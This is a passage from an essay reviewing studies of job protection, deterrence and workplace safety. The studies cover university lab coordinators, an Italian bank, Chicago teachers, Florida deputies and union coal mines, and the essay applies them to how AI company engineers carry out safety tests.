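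Threatening to dismiss scientists would have been useless here, because they thought they were following the rules. They needed accurate information, which the coordinators sometimes gave them individually. Basbug and colleagues describe a department head who had repeatedly failed to take his annual safety training. His coordinator visited his office, sat next to him and spent two hours going through the course with him. He complained about some of the rules, learned something about chemical waste, and suggested improvements. No university could do this for every professor, but few professors needed it.

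### Persuasion without the power to dismiss

The coordinators' methods worked well enough for the EPA to lift the consent decree in its seventh year, though the agency accepted that compliance was not perfect. A safety system whose inspectors have no power over anyone's job can therefore satisfy a regulator. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from persuasion, because they had no similar university without coordinators for comparison.

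Huising and Silbey thought that the coordinators needed three conditions in addition to friendly relationships. The first was a credible outside inspector, and everyone knew that the EPA would come back to check. The second was a lot of unscheduled time, which the coordinators had because their fixed duties amounted to little more than two inspections a year and some meetings. The third was that their superiors let them decide how to use that time. A safety team with five days to test a model before launch lacks the time and, in many cases, the outside inspector.

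Persuasion also failed with some scientists. Some laboratories were still accumulating violations years after the coordinators arrived, according to the records of Basbug and colleagues, if they studied the same university. For these cases the university had a stronger threat that didn't involve dismissal. One coordinator described a professor whose laboratory failed two or three inspections in a row. In its third letter, the university warned that it would close the laboratory until he fixed the problems, and that federal law would require it to tell the agencies funding him.

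According to Basbug and colleagues, the third letter always got a positive response, even though the university had never closed a laboratory over safety violations. The p × q × L model helps explain why. Tenure brings q, the chance of dismissal, close to zero, so the professor has little to fear from a threat to his job. But suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance the university will close his laboratory for a month, which would cost him $100,000 in wasted salaries and spoiled experiments. Even with tenure, ignoring the letter then has an expected cost of $20,000, while tidying up might take an afternoon.

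The threat might stop working if a professor refused to comply and the university backed down. It also depends on leaders being willing to interrupt a valuable scientist's work, and they may be least willing when she brings in the most money.

An AI company could use the same approach by withholding computing power from a research team until the team had run the required safety tests. That could work even on scarce researchers whom the company is afraid to fire, although those with good job prospects elsewhere could still threaten to leave. The company would also need inspectors who understood the tests well enough to recognise a weak one, because a team could otherwise get its computing power back by running a test that was bound to find nothing.

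## Bank staff, teachers and state managers when dismissal rules change

When dismissal rules change, people stay in the same jobs while their protection changes, so researchers can separate the effect of job protection from that of prestige, which they could not do with university tenure. Researchers have studied such changes among bank clerks, teachers and state officials, but most measured attendance, opinions or patents rather than safety.

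### Absence at an Italian bank

In the 1990s, if a judge ruled that a large Italian company had dismissed a worker without a justified reason, the company had to take the worker back and pay the wages lost during the case, which typically lasted at least a year. But at one of the country's largest banks, new staff had almost no protection during their 12-week probation. *Absenteeism and employment protection* (Ichino and Riphahn, 2004) compares the same employees before and after they gained protection.

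In *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort* (2005), Ichino and Riphahn followed 858 new employees for a year each. The employees missed 0.68% of their working time because of reported illness during probation, and 1.50% afterwards. Over the 40 weeks after probation, the average employee missed about three days, instead of the 1.4 days expected at the earlier rate. The estimate barely changed when Ichino and Riphahn allowed for the season, the employee's age, sex and education, and conditions at the branch. The increase was clearest among men.

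The end of probation at the bank lowered q, the chance of dismissal after a breach in the p × q × L model, without changing the employee's other job prospects, so it is a fairly clean test of job protection. The main weakness is that newcomers on probation are also trying to impress the people who will later promote them, and might come to work with a cold for those three months even if nobody could fire them. Absence did not rise gradually over the year, which counts against the idea that enthusiasm slowly wore off, but people may have relaxed as soon as the assessment was over.

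Ichino and Riphahn also made two broader comparisons, which point the same way but are weaker because they compare different people.

| Comparison | Absence with less protection | Absence with more protection | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New staff at the bank, during and after probation | 0.68% | 1.50% | Newcomers may be on their best behaviour for other reasons |
| Italian companies with fewer than 20 employees and larger ones | 1.6% | 2.7% | Large companies differ in other ways, such as having colleagues who can cover for someone |
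| German private-sector staff and public-sector staff who are almost impossible to dismiss | 4.2% | 5.8% | The protected group are all at least 40 with 15 years' service, so their health may be worse than the survey could measure |

The figures for companies and for Germany account for differences in age, education, health and type of work. All three comparisons suggest that some people take more time off when they are harder to dismiss.

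Ichino and Riphahn did not conclude that governments should weaken job protection. A clerk who comes in with flu may infect her colleagues or get worse, so some of the extra absence may have been useful. They also pointed out that if every employer could dismiss people more easily, employers might hire more readily. A dismissed clerk would then find another job sooner, so clerks would fear dismissal less than they did when only newcomers at one bank faced the threat.

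The study provides little evidence about managers. Nearly all the employees joined at the lowest grade, and the bank's managers did not have the same protection.

### Teachers in Chicago

A 2004 agreement between Chicago's public schools and the teachers' union let principals dismiss probationary teachers, those with less than five years' experience, for any reason and without the usual hearings. Tenured teachers kept their protection, so they provide a comparison group. Jacob (2013), in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Teacher Effort*, estimated that the policy cut teachers' annual absences by about 10% and the number of teachers who were often absent by 25%.

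Most of the reduction in absences came from changes in who was teaching. Jacob found only modest evidence that young teachers without tenure changed their behaviour, so the reduction does not prove that fear of dismissal makes teachers turn up more.

For example, suppose the 100 teachers in a school district miss a total of 1,000 days a year. Five of them miss 25 days each, and the other 95 miss about nine days each. If principals replace the five with teachers who also miss about nine days, the total falls by 8%, to about 921, even though the teachers who stayed miss as many days as before.

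The p × q × L model describes how one person responds to a threat, so it leaves out how an employer changes its staff over time. At an AI company, these staff changes could be more important. A director who resents safety tests could gradually replace the engineers who insist on them, and after a few years there might be no engineers left who would need to be threatened.

Jacob's inference could be wrong, mainly because something else may have changed for probationary teachers at the same time, such as who applied for the jobs. Attendance is also only one part of a teacher's performance, so a principal could lower the absence rate and still harm pupils by dismissing an excellent teacher who was often absent.

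### State managers in Georgia and Florida

Two American states changed the dismissal rules for officials whose work is closer to that of mid-level staff at an AI company. Georgia hired new state employees at will from July 1996, while existing employees kept their protection. In 2001, Florida's Service First reform made supervisors and managers at-will employees but left most of the staff below them protected. Schedule Policy/Career made a similar change for senior federal officials 25 years later.

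Georgia's reform could have made a good natural experiment. A researcher could have compared employees hired in June 1996, who had protection, with those hired for the same offices in July, who did not, and measured how often each group made errors, missed deadlines or reported problems. The comparison would have become harder over time as people changed jobs and the protected group grew older, but the first few years might have been very informative.

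Florida would have been harder to study because Service First also changed pay grades and the role of seniority in layoffs. If supervisors behaved differently in 2002, it would have been hard to tell which change caused it.

The best-known studies of these reforms asked personnel managers for their opinions instead. Stephen Condrey and Paul Battaglio surveyed human resources professionals in Georgia, and other scholars ran similar surveys in Florida and Texas. They asked whether at-will employment made staff more responsive to their agency's goals and whether employees trusted management. They also asked whether officials had misused the power to dismiss staff and whether employees had become afraid to speak up.

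Many personnel managers thought that at-will employment made agencies more responsive. But Battaglio and Condrey concluded in *Reforming Public Management* (2009) that it may also undermine the trust between staff and managers that agencies need to work well. Jerrell Coggburn's survey of Texas personnel directors (2006) suggested that agencies that could dismiss staff at will often still looked for a good reason first. If so, the chance of dismissal may have changed much less than the law did.

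These surveys are weaker evidence than the absence records, even though absence is a less interesting outcome. A personnel manager will know about dismissals because she handled the paperwork, but not about an inspector who noticed a problem and decided to keep quiet. She is also partly judging her own department, and may be reluctant to say that it has frightened people or dismissed them unfairly.

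A single experience can also shape several of her answers. If she once saw a competent colleague lose his job to somebody's friend, she may report low trust, more misuse and more fear. The survey would then show a strong link between misuse and distrust in her answers without showing how common either was in her agency. She can also only guess how staff in Georgia would have behaved if they had kept their protection.

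### Protection and invention

Job protection might also make people work harder at something whose reward comes much later. *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation* (Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, 2014) found that American laws against unjust dismissal led to more innovation and more new companies. The effect was strongest for laws that stop employers from acting in bad faith, for instance by firing a salesman just before his commission is due.

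Their explanation depends on a promise that an employee cannot enforce. Suppose a company promises an engineer a large bonus if her invention works. Once the company has the invention, it could fire her, or threaten to, to avoid paying. If she expects this, she will put less effort into the invention. A law against bad-faith dismissal makes the promise more believable, so she works harder and the company gets more inventions.

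State courts adopted these rules at different times, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, so the researchers could compare companies in states that had just adopted a rule with those in states that had not. After courts adopted the rule against dismissal in bad faith, companies' patents rose by about 12% and citations to those patents by about 19%. The increase appeared only in industries that innovate a lot, which fits the explanation. The main weakness of the comparison is that those states may have been changing in other ways that helped inventive companies. Patents also depend on lawyers and company strategy, and many good ideas never become patents.

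This is a useful corrective to the bank study because people who are hard to dismiss may take a few more days off and still do better work on difficult projects.

It is less clear that the same thing would happen with safety tests. An employer normally wants an invention to succeed, and the employee's only worry is that the employer won't share the profits. But a better test for whether a model can carry out cyberattacks may mainly delay a launch. Protection could give an engineer the confidence to try inventing one, but her director may not want her to succeed. An AI company's engineers could just as well use their job security to take risks with more capable models.

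### Ten ticks on a release checklist

The bank could easily see who was at her desk, but it is much harder for an AI company to tell whether an engineer tested a model well. Visible compliance is what a superior can check at a glance, such as attendance or a signed form. Care is the effort that determines the quality of the work, and a superior may not notice it is missing until something goes wrong.

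The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 that when a job has several parts and an employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards or punishments for the measured parts draw effort away from the rest.

Suppose an AI company requires ten tests before a release, each covering a different area, and an engineer ticks a box after each one. A careful test takes eight hours and a superficial one takes an hour. She has 40 hours in total. The model is dangerous in one of the ten areas, but nobody knows which. A careful test of that area has a 90% chance of revealing the danger, and a superficial test has a 10% chance.

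If she could lose her job over a blank box, she will tick all ten. She has time for four careful tests and six superficial ones, which gives her a 42% chance of finding the danger (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1). If she is hard to dismiss, she might do five tests carefully and leave the other five boxes blank, which raises her chance to 45%.

Those two figures are almost the same, but the director learns much more from the second checklist. He can see from its five blank boxes that the testing is half finished and postpone the release, whereas with ten ticks the job looks complete.

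This assumes that the protected engineer cares about the tests. If she doesn't, she might do two of them properly and leave the other eight boxes blank. Her chance of finding the danger would be 18%, and the threat of dismissal would then more than double that chance. The blank boxes would still be a warning, if the director was willing to act on it.

The company could catch careless testing more often by having a second engineer repeat one of the ten tests, chosen at random. If six were superficial, the second engineer would have a 60% chance of repeating one of them. The first engineer would then risk dismissal for careless tests as well as for blank boxes. But nobody can do ten careful tests in 40 hours, so unless the company also lets people leave boxes blank, it would be punishing the engineer for a schedule that the product manager set.

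### Injuries after a ban on retaliation

A few recent studies measure safety itself. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, studied what happened when American state courts adopted the "public policy exception" to at-will employment. The exception stops employers from firing people for obeying the law or using certain legal rights. Over time it came to cover workers who claim compensation for an injury or report illegal conditions.

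California was the only state with the exception in 1970, but 42 states had it by 1990. Johnson and his co-authors compared injury rates in each state before and after it adopted the exception, using states that had not adopted it as a comparison group. For most of their analysis, they measured injuries by counting the inspections that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, must carry out after any accident that kills a worker or hospitalises at least three.

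Serious injuries fell by 11 to 13% after a state adopted the exception. Separate records of deaths at work gave almost the same result, although they covered different years and states.

In the years before adoption, injury rates in the states that adopted the exception had not been moving differently from those in other states, and deaths outside work did not follow the same pattern. Both findings make it less likely that these states were getting safer anyway. The timing was also partly accidental, since a court could adopt the exception only when somebody brought a suitable case.

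Johnson and colleagues argue that employers behaved differently because hazards cost them more once workers could complain or claim compensation without fear. Lower injury rates alone can't show this, so they used routine OSHA inspections, which the agency schedules by industry or type of hazard and not in response to an accident. Inspectors score each violation by how severe an injury it could cause and how likely that injury is. Outside construction, the total score fell by 13.5% after a state adopted the exception.

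This result is less certain than the fall in injuries. In the simplest comparison, the change was small and could easily have been due to chance. It became clear only when the researchers controlled for regional changes and each state's trend. They excluded construction because its short contracts make dismissal rules less relevant, and the effect was weaker when they included it.

State courts also adopted two broader exceptions to at-will employment. One holds employers to promises of job security that they have made or implied, and the other is the rule against bad faith that Acharya and colleagues linked to innovation. Neither had a reliable effect on injuries, whereas protecting people who object made workplaces safer. This is probably the most relevant finding for AI companies, because it separates protection for objectors from protection for everyone. However, courts have mostly used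 the bad-faith rule in cases about the timing of a dismissal, so it is much weaker than tenure or civil-service protection.

The size of the penalty seems to matter too. Under the public policy exception, a worker can sue for punitive damages, which go beyond her losses and can be very large. Many state legislatures also passed laws against retaliation, but most of these allowed smaller awards, and on average they had little or no effect on injuries. The laws that allowed punitive damages reduced injuries more.

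An AI company might respond the same way if ignoring an engineer's warning became expensive. The factories in these studies already faced fines and higher insurance premiums when workers reported hazards or injuries. If an engineer reports that a cyberattack test is superficial and no regulator or customer acts on her report, protecting her job gives the company a much weaker reason to improve the test than the factories had to respond to their workers' reports.

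Protection from lawsuits may have a similar effect to protection from dismissal. Many states have anti-SLAPP laws, which let people quickly defeat lawsuits meant to silence them. Bozos's *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work* compares workplaces of the same company in different states. Injury rates fell at workplaces in states that adopted these laws, relative to the company's other workplaces, and stronger laws had larger effects. This is relevant to people like Liguori, who was prepared for Google DeepMind to fire her but worried more about Google suing her.

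Injuries fell more in industries where workers change jobs often. That fits the p × q × L model, since people who can easily find other work lose less by speaking up and may have needed only protection from a lawsuit. Companies in those industries may also worry more about their reputation with potential hires.

The public policy exception had a much larger effect in unionised workplaces, even though most union contracts already required a good reason for dismissal. Johnson and colleagues think this is because unions tell workers about their rights and help them file claims. A worker without a union may never hear that a court has made it safer to complain, and if she doesn't know about the right, her employer has little reason to fear that she will use it.

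## Sheriffs' deputies and coal miners: union protection with opposite results

Unions usually make their members harder to dismiss, and studies of two American occupations suggest that this protection can improve safety or worsen it. After a court gave sheriffs' deputies in Florida the right to bargain collectively, their recorded violent misconduct rose by about 40%. But unionized coal mines had fewer serious injuries and deaths than similar non-union mines, possibly because an unsafe mine mainly endangers the miners themselves, while a violent deputy mainly endangers other people.

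Unions negotiate over pay, hours and working conditions as well as discipline, so neither study isolates the effect of making people harder to dismiss.

### A court ruling in Florida

In Florida, county sheriffs' deputies and city police do similar work. City police gained the right to bargain collectively in 1968, but most deputies lacked it because the courts regarded them as the sheriff's appointees rather than employees. In January 2003, the Florida Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that deputies had the right too.

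Dharmapala, McAdams and Rappaport (2018) used the ruling as a natural experiment in *Collective Bargaining Rights and Police Misconduct*. They compared records from 1996 to 2015 for 58 sheriffs' offices that gained the right to bargain collectively and 258 police departments. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they estimated what would have happened at the sheriffs' offices without the ruling from the change at the police departments.

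| Violent incidents per agency per year | 1996–2002 | 2003–2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheriffs' offices | 0.51 | 0.62 | +21% |
| Police departments | 0.24 | 0.20 | −18% |

If violence at the sheriffs' offices had also fallen by 18%, their average after the ruling would have been 0.42. It was 0.62, about 47% higher. Part of that gap had other causes, such as faster growth in the number of deputies. A regression that controlled for the number of officers, arrests, the local population, unemployment and lasting differences between agencies reduced the estimate to 40%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 79%.

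Violent incidents are rare, so the 40% increase is less dramatic in absolute terms. For a typical sheriff's office, which had 210 officers, it means one extra violent incident every five years.

The incidents come from a state database, to which local agencies must report any allegation of a crime or excessive force that they uphold. Dharmapala and colleagues counted only actual or threatened violence, which was mostly assault, excessive force, domestic violence and sexual offences. Leaving out domestic violence, much of which probably happened off duty, made little difference to the results.

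The comparison is valid only if violence at the two kinds of agency would have followed the same trend without the ruling. Nobody can observe that, but the trends were roughly parallel before 2003. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the ruling had come in 2000 or 2001, they found no effect. The size of the estimate is less certain. It falls to about 31% without the data from 2006, when violence at sheriffs' offices jumped for unknown reasons, and to about 30% when the analysis uses incidents per officer.

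### How a union can weaken discipline

In the p × q × L model, better pay under a union contract should make deputies more careful because it raises L, the loss from dismissal. But the contract may also make misconduct harder to investigate, which lowers p, and punishments easier to overturn, which lowers q.

Suppose a violent deputy has a 20% chance of being detected and a 50% chance of being dismissed if caught, and his job is worth $100,000 more to him than his next best job. His expected cost from being violent is $10,000. If a contract raises his pay so that the job is worth $110,000 more, but lowers the chance of detection to 15% and the chance of dismissal if caught to 30%, his expected cost falls to about $5,000.

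Dharmapala and colleagues give examples of contract terms that could have this effect. In Coral Springs, officers could challenge any punishment before an arbitrator. In Hialeah, the city could not discipline an officer if its internal investigation took more than 60 days, except in criminal cases. Coral Gables agreed to limit how long it kept disciplinary records. However, all three contracts covered city police, and the researchers were still collecting contracts, so they could not show which terms mattered for deputies.

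A union may also make officers more loyal to one another and less willing to report a colleague. That would lower p even if the contract did not mention discipline.

Contract terms don't easily explain the results. By 2006 only 18 of the 58 sheriffs' offices had a union contract, though those 18 employed more than half of the deputies. Violence rose by about 45% at offices that signed a contract and 38% at those that never did, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the increases differed. Dharmapala and colleagues suggest that sheriffs without a union became more lenient to discourage deputies from forming one. For instance, a sheriff might have stopped ignoring procedural rights that Florida law already gave deputies. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence of it.

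Deputies already in the job seem to have changed their behaviour after the ruling, so the increase in incidents was probably not due only to more aggressive recruits. In the published version of the study, Dharmapala, McAdams and Rappaport (2022) counted only incidents involving officers hired before the ruling and found a similar increase. In Chicago's schools, by contrast, most of the fall in absence came from changes in who was teaching.

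### Doubts about the Florida result

The rise in recorded violence could reflect better record-keeping. A sheriff who used to handle complaints informally might open a formal file once he had to deal with a union. But that doesn't easily explain the rise at offices without a contract. In ProMarket, the researchers argued that bargaining rights would probably make agencies less likely to uphold complaints and discourage people from making them. If so, the true increase was larger than the recorded one.

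A study by Felipe Goncalves is harder to reconcile with theirs. He used similar Florida data to compare agencies where officers had voted for a union with agencies where they had voted against one. He found no significant effect on misconduct, and his estimates rule out an increase of more than about 10 to 20%.

Dharmapala and colleagues reply that most of Goncalves's agencies were city police departments, which had bargaining rights throughout, and that he looked at more than violence. Both studies could be correct if gaining the right to form a union changes behaviour more than forming one does. That would be a little strange, though, because deputies need a union to negotiate new disciplinary rules.

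Evidence from other states supports the direction of the Florida result. Cunningham, Feir and Gillezeau (2021), in *Collective Bargaining Rights, Policing, and Civilian Deaths*, studied the period from 1959 to 1988, when many states began to require local governments to bargain with police unions. The number of civilians killed by police barely changed in the first three years after the requirement began, about as long as officers need to form a union and negotiate a contract. The number then rose, almost entirely among non-white people. They attribute about 10% of all police killings of non-white civilians in those decades to bargaining rights. They found a similar increase when they compared neighbouring counties across state borders.

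### Fewer deaths in union mines

*Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) compared American underground coal mines with and without a union from 1993 to 2010. It covered more than 2,600 mines, about 350 of which had a union at some point. Traumatic injuries, such as fractures, burns and amputations, were an estimated 24% less frequent in union mines (95% confidence interval 14 to 32%), and deaths were about 65% less frequent (29 to 83%). The interval for deaths is wide partly because there were few of them, with 75 in union mines over the 18 years.

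Minor injuries show the opposite pattern. Union mines reported about 35% more non-traumatic injuries, such as strains that build up over time, and about 15% more injuries overall. Morantz thinks this is probably because non-union miners are more afraid to report an injury, or less used to thinking of a sore back as one. She puts more weight on deaths and traumatic injuries because a company can hardly hide a death.

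Unlike the Florida study, this one had no court ruling to separate the effect of a union from everything else about a mine. Morantz had to control for other differences, including:

- the size of the mine and of the company that controlled it
- the mine's age, productivity and region
- its recent injuries and safety penalties
- whether it used longwall mining, in which a machine shears coal from a long face

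For 1998 onwards, she could also use confidential data on coal bed thickness, reserve size and mining methods. With these data, the estimated reduction in traumatic injuries was slightly larger, at 31%. The estimated reduction in deaths was 58%, though this was less certain.

She could not control for the miners' age, experience or pay. Union miners were older on average and may also have been more experienced. If experienced miners have fewer accidents, some of the apparent benefit of unions would come from experience. Most researchers think that dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, which would make her estimate of the benefit too low. The estimate could also be too high, because companies that neglect safety may also be good at defeating unions.

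Comparing each mine with itself before and after it gained or lost a union would remove the effect of lasting differences between mines. In the 164 mines that switched, deaths were 62% less frequent under a union, but traumatic injuries did not change significantly. Morantz distrusts these figures because more than half of the mines had a major disruption around the time of the switch, such as a new owner or a collapse in production. Other researchers would also have trouble repeating her analysis, because the government agency that supplied the union data does not let her share it.

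### What the miners' union could do

The United Mine Workers of America, the main coal miners' union, has safety committees at individual mines. Committee members monitor conditions, inspect the mine themselves and train other miners. They also accompany federal inspectors and attend meetings before and after the visit. An inspector who arrives for a day can therefore learn from someone who works there which tunnel has a bad roof. In extreme cases, the union's contract with an association of mine operators allows a committee to shut down a dangerous section of the mine.

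Federal law also protects any miner, union or non-union, who refuses a task because he honestly and reasonably believes it is dangerous. The legal right therefore can't explain why union mines are safer, but a miner may be more willing to use it if a committee will defend him. Similarly, Johnson and his co-authors found that legal protection against retaliation reduced injuries more in unionised workplaces.

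These powers seem to work only when people know how to use them. Most studies of coal mines in the 1970s and 1980s found that union mines were no safer than non-union mines or reported more injuries. In Morantz's data, unionization was associated with only 8% fewer traumatic injuries from 1993 to 1998, which could have been due to chance, but over 30% fewer in later years. She thinks this is most likely because the union needed many years to train its safety committees. Strikes and poor relations with employers may also have limited the union's effect in the earlier years.

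### Who gets hurt

The opposite results would make sense if job protection supports a safety rule when the protected workers bear the danger, and weakens it when outsiders do. To include this in the p × q × L model, let h be the expected harm to the worker himself if he breaks the rule. He breaks it only if his gain is larger than

p × q × L + h.

Suppose a miner could save $100 worth of time by working under an unsecured roof. The threat of dismissal deters him as much as a $150 loss would without a union, and as much as a $15 loss with one. The risk to his own life deters him as much as a $200 loss. He waits for someone to secure the roof in either case, because the risk to his life alone outweighs the time he would save. A deputy who hits a handcuffed suspect is in little physical danger. If he also has no moral objection to violence, the threat of punishment may be all that restrains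 him, and a union contract can remove much of that threat.

Whether workers bear the danger themselves also affects what their union asks for. A miners' union has a reason to negotiate the right to close a dangerous tunnel, because its members benefit. Deputies benefit from a contract that makes complaints harder to prove, and the civilians who might complain take no part in the negotiations. Similarly, in university laboratories, a tenured professor can ignore a safety rule while a technician handles the chemicals.

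Some evidence fits this explanation less well. Miners were also in danger in the 1970s, when studies found no benefit from their union, so an interest in safety is not enough. Cunningham and colleagues found that bargaining rights did not reduce the number of police officers killed on duty, though one might expect a police union to make its members safer. A contract may have little influence over whether someone shoots at an officer.

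Cunningham and colleagues did not see killings of white people rise along with killings of non-white people after officers gained bargaining rights. This suggests that the rights did not make officers readier to shoot in every risky situation. Perhaps officers expected less trouble after killing a non-white person. If so, outsiders differ greatly in how well they can defend themselves. Finally, people do not act only for their own safety. Google DeepMind staff, for example, campaigned against military contracts.

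### Other explanations for the difference

Differences in reporting probably don't explain the contrast. Union miners' greater willingness to report injuries would make their mines look more dangerous, and unionized deputies' greater power to defeat complaints would make their offices look less violent. Both would hide the results that the researchers found. More formal record-keeping at unionized sheriffs' offices is a possible exception, because it could make those offices look more violent.

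Outside inspection is a stronger possible explanation. Federal inspectors visit coal mines regularly, and Morantz found in earlier research that they spent more time at union mines and proposed higher fines for serious violations. But attracting more inspection may not be the main way unions improve safety, because the inspection gap between union and nonunion mines was smallest at large mines, where the safety benefit was largest. Among the largest quarter of mines, those with a union had 30% fewer traumatic injuries, while the smaller half showed no clear reduction.

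Florida's state authorities can also bar an officer from working for any law-enforcement agency in the state, but they learn of most misconduct from the officer's own employer. If a union makes a sheriff less willing to uphold complaints, the state may never hear about them.

The terms of the contracts may matter more than who bears the danger. Union contracts in any occupation usually protect workers from unjustified dismissal, but the miners' contract also gave workers a way to stop dangerous work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of 178 police contracts that found terms requiring the destruction of disciplinary records and banning civilian oversight. Unions can also seek such protection through politics. *Police Collective Bargaining and Police Violence* (2024), published by a labour research centre at Harvard, describes police unions as blocking efforts to increase public oversight.

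These two explanations overlap, because unions negotiate for what their members want. To separate them, researchers would need miners whose contract covered only pay and dismissal. If their mines were just as safe as those with strong committees, the miners' own interest in safety would be the better explanation.

Who creates the hazard may also matter. A deputy commits the violence himself, so protecting him from dismissal protects the person who broke the rule. In a mine, the company usually decides how much to spend on supporting the roof, and a protected miner can object. Johnson and his co-authors found that protection for objectors reduced injuries, which fits this explanation. If it is right, job protection could help outsiders when it covers employees who object on their behalf. For example, a protected nurse could report that her hospital has too few staff, which mostly endangers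 patients.

### Whether AI engineers are more like deputies or miners

AI development looks more like policing than coal mining in terms of who would get hurt. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the victims will be patients, and they may never learn that an engineer left a test unfinished. Like the deputy, the engineer has little to fear for her own safety, and the people she endangers can't complain to her employer.

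AI development looks more like mining when executives create the hazard. If they allow five days for a test that needs three weeks, the engineer is among the first to see the problem, and job protection makes it easier for her to object. But she has nothing like the miners' safety committee, whose members accompany inspectors as a normal part of their work. OpenAI dismissed a researcher who had been its contact for an outside investigation.

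Some AI researchers, such as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, think they share the danger from AI, but this gives them a weaker selfish reason to be careful than a miner has. Suppose an engineer values her life at $10 million, and doing one test properly lowers the chance that AI kills her by one in a million. The test is worth $10 to her in personal safety. If a miner values his life at the same amount, and securing a roof lowers his chance of death by one in 50,000, securing it is worth $200 to him.

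If the same test lowered the risk by one in a million for all eight billion people, it would prevent 8,000 deaths on average. An engineer who cares even slightly about strangers therefore has a much stronger reason to do the test than one who fears only for herself. Job protection would probably make her object more persistently, but it would not give a colleague who doubts the danger any reason to test more carefully.

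The terms of a union contract at an AI company would matter for the same reason. A contract like the miners' could let a staff committee halt a dangerous training run and accompany outside evaluators. Under one like Hialeah's, a product manager who skipped a test could escape punishment because the investigation took 61 days. A union would negotiate for what most of its members wanted, and many members might own shares that would gain value from an early launch.
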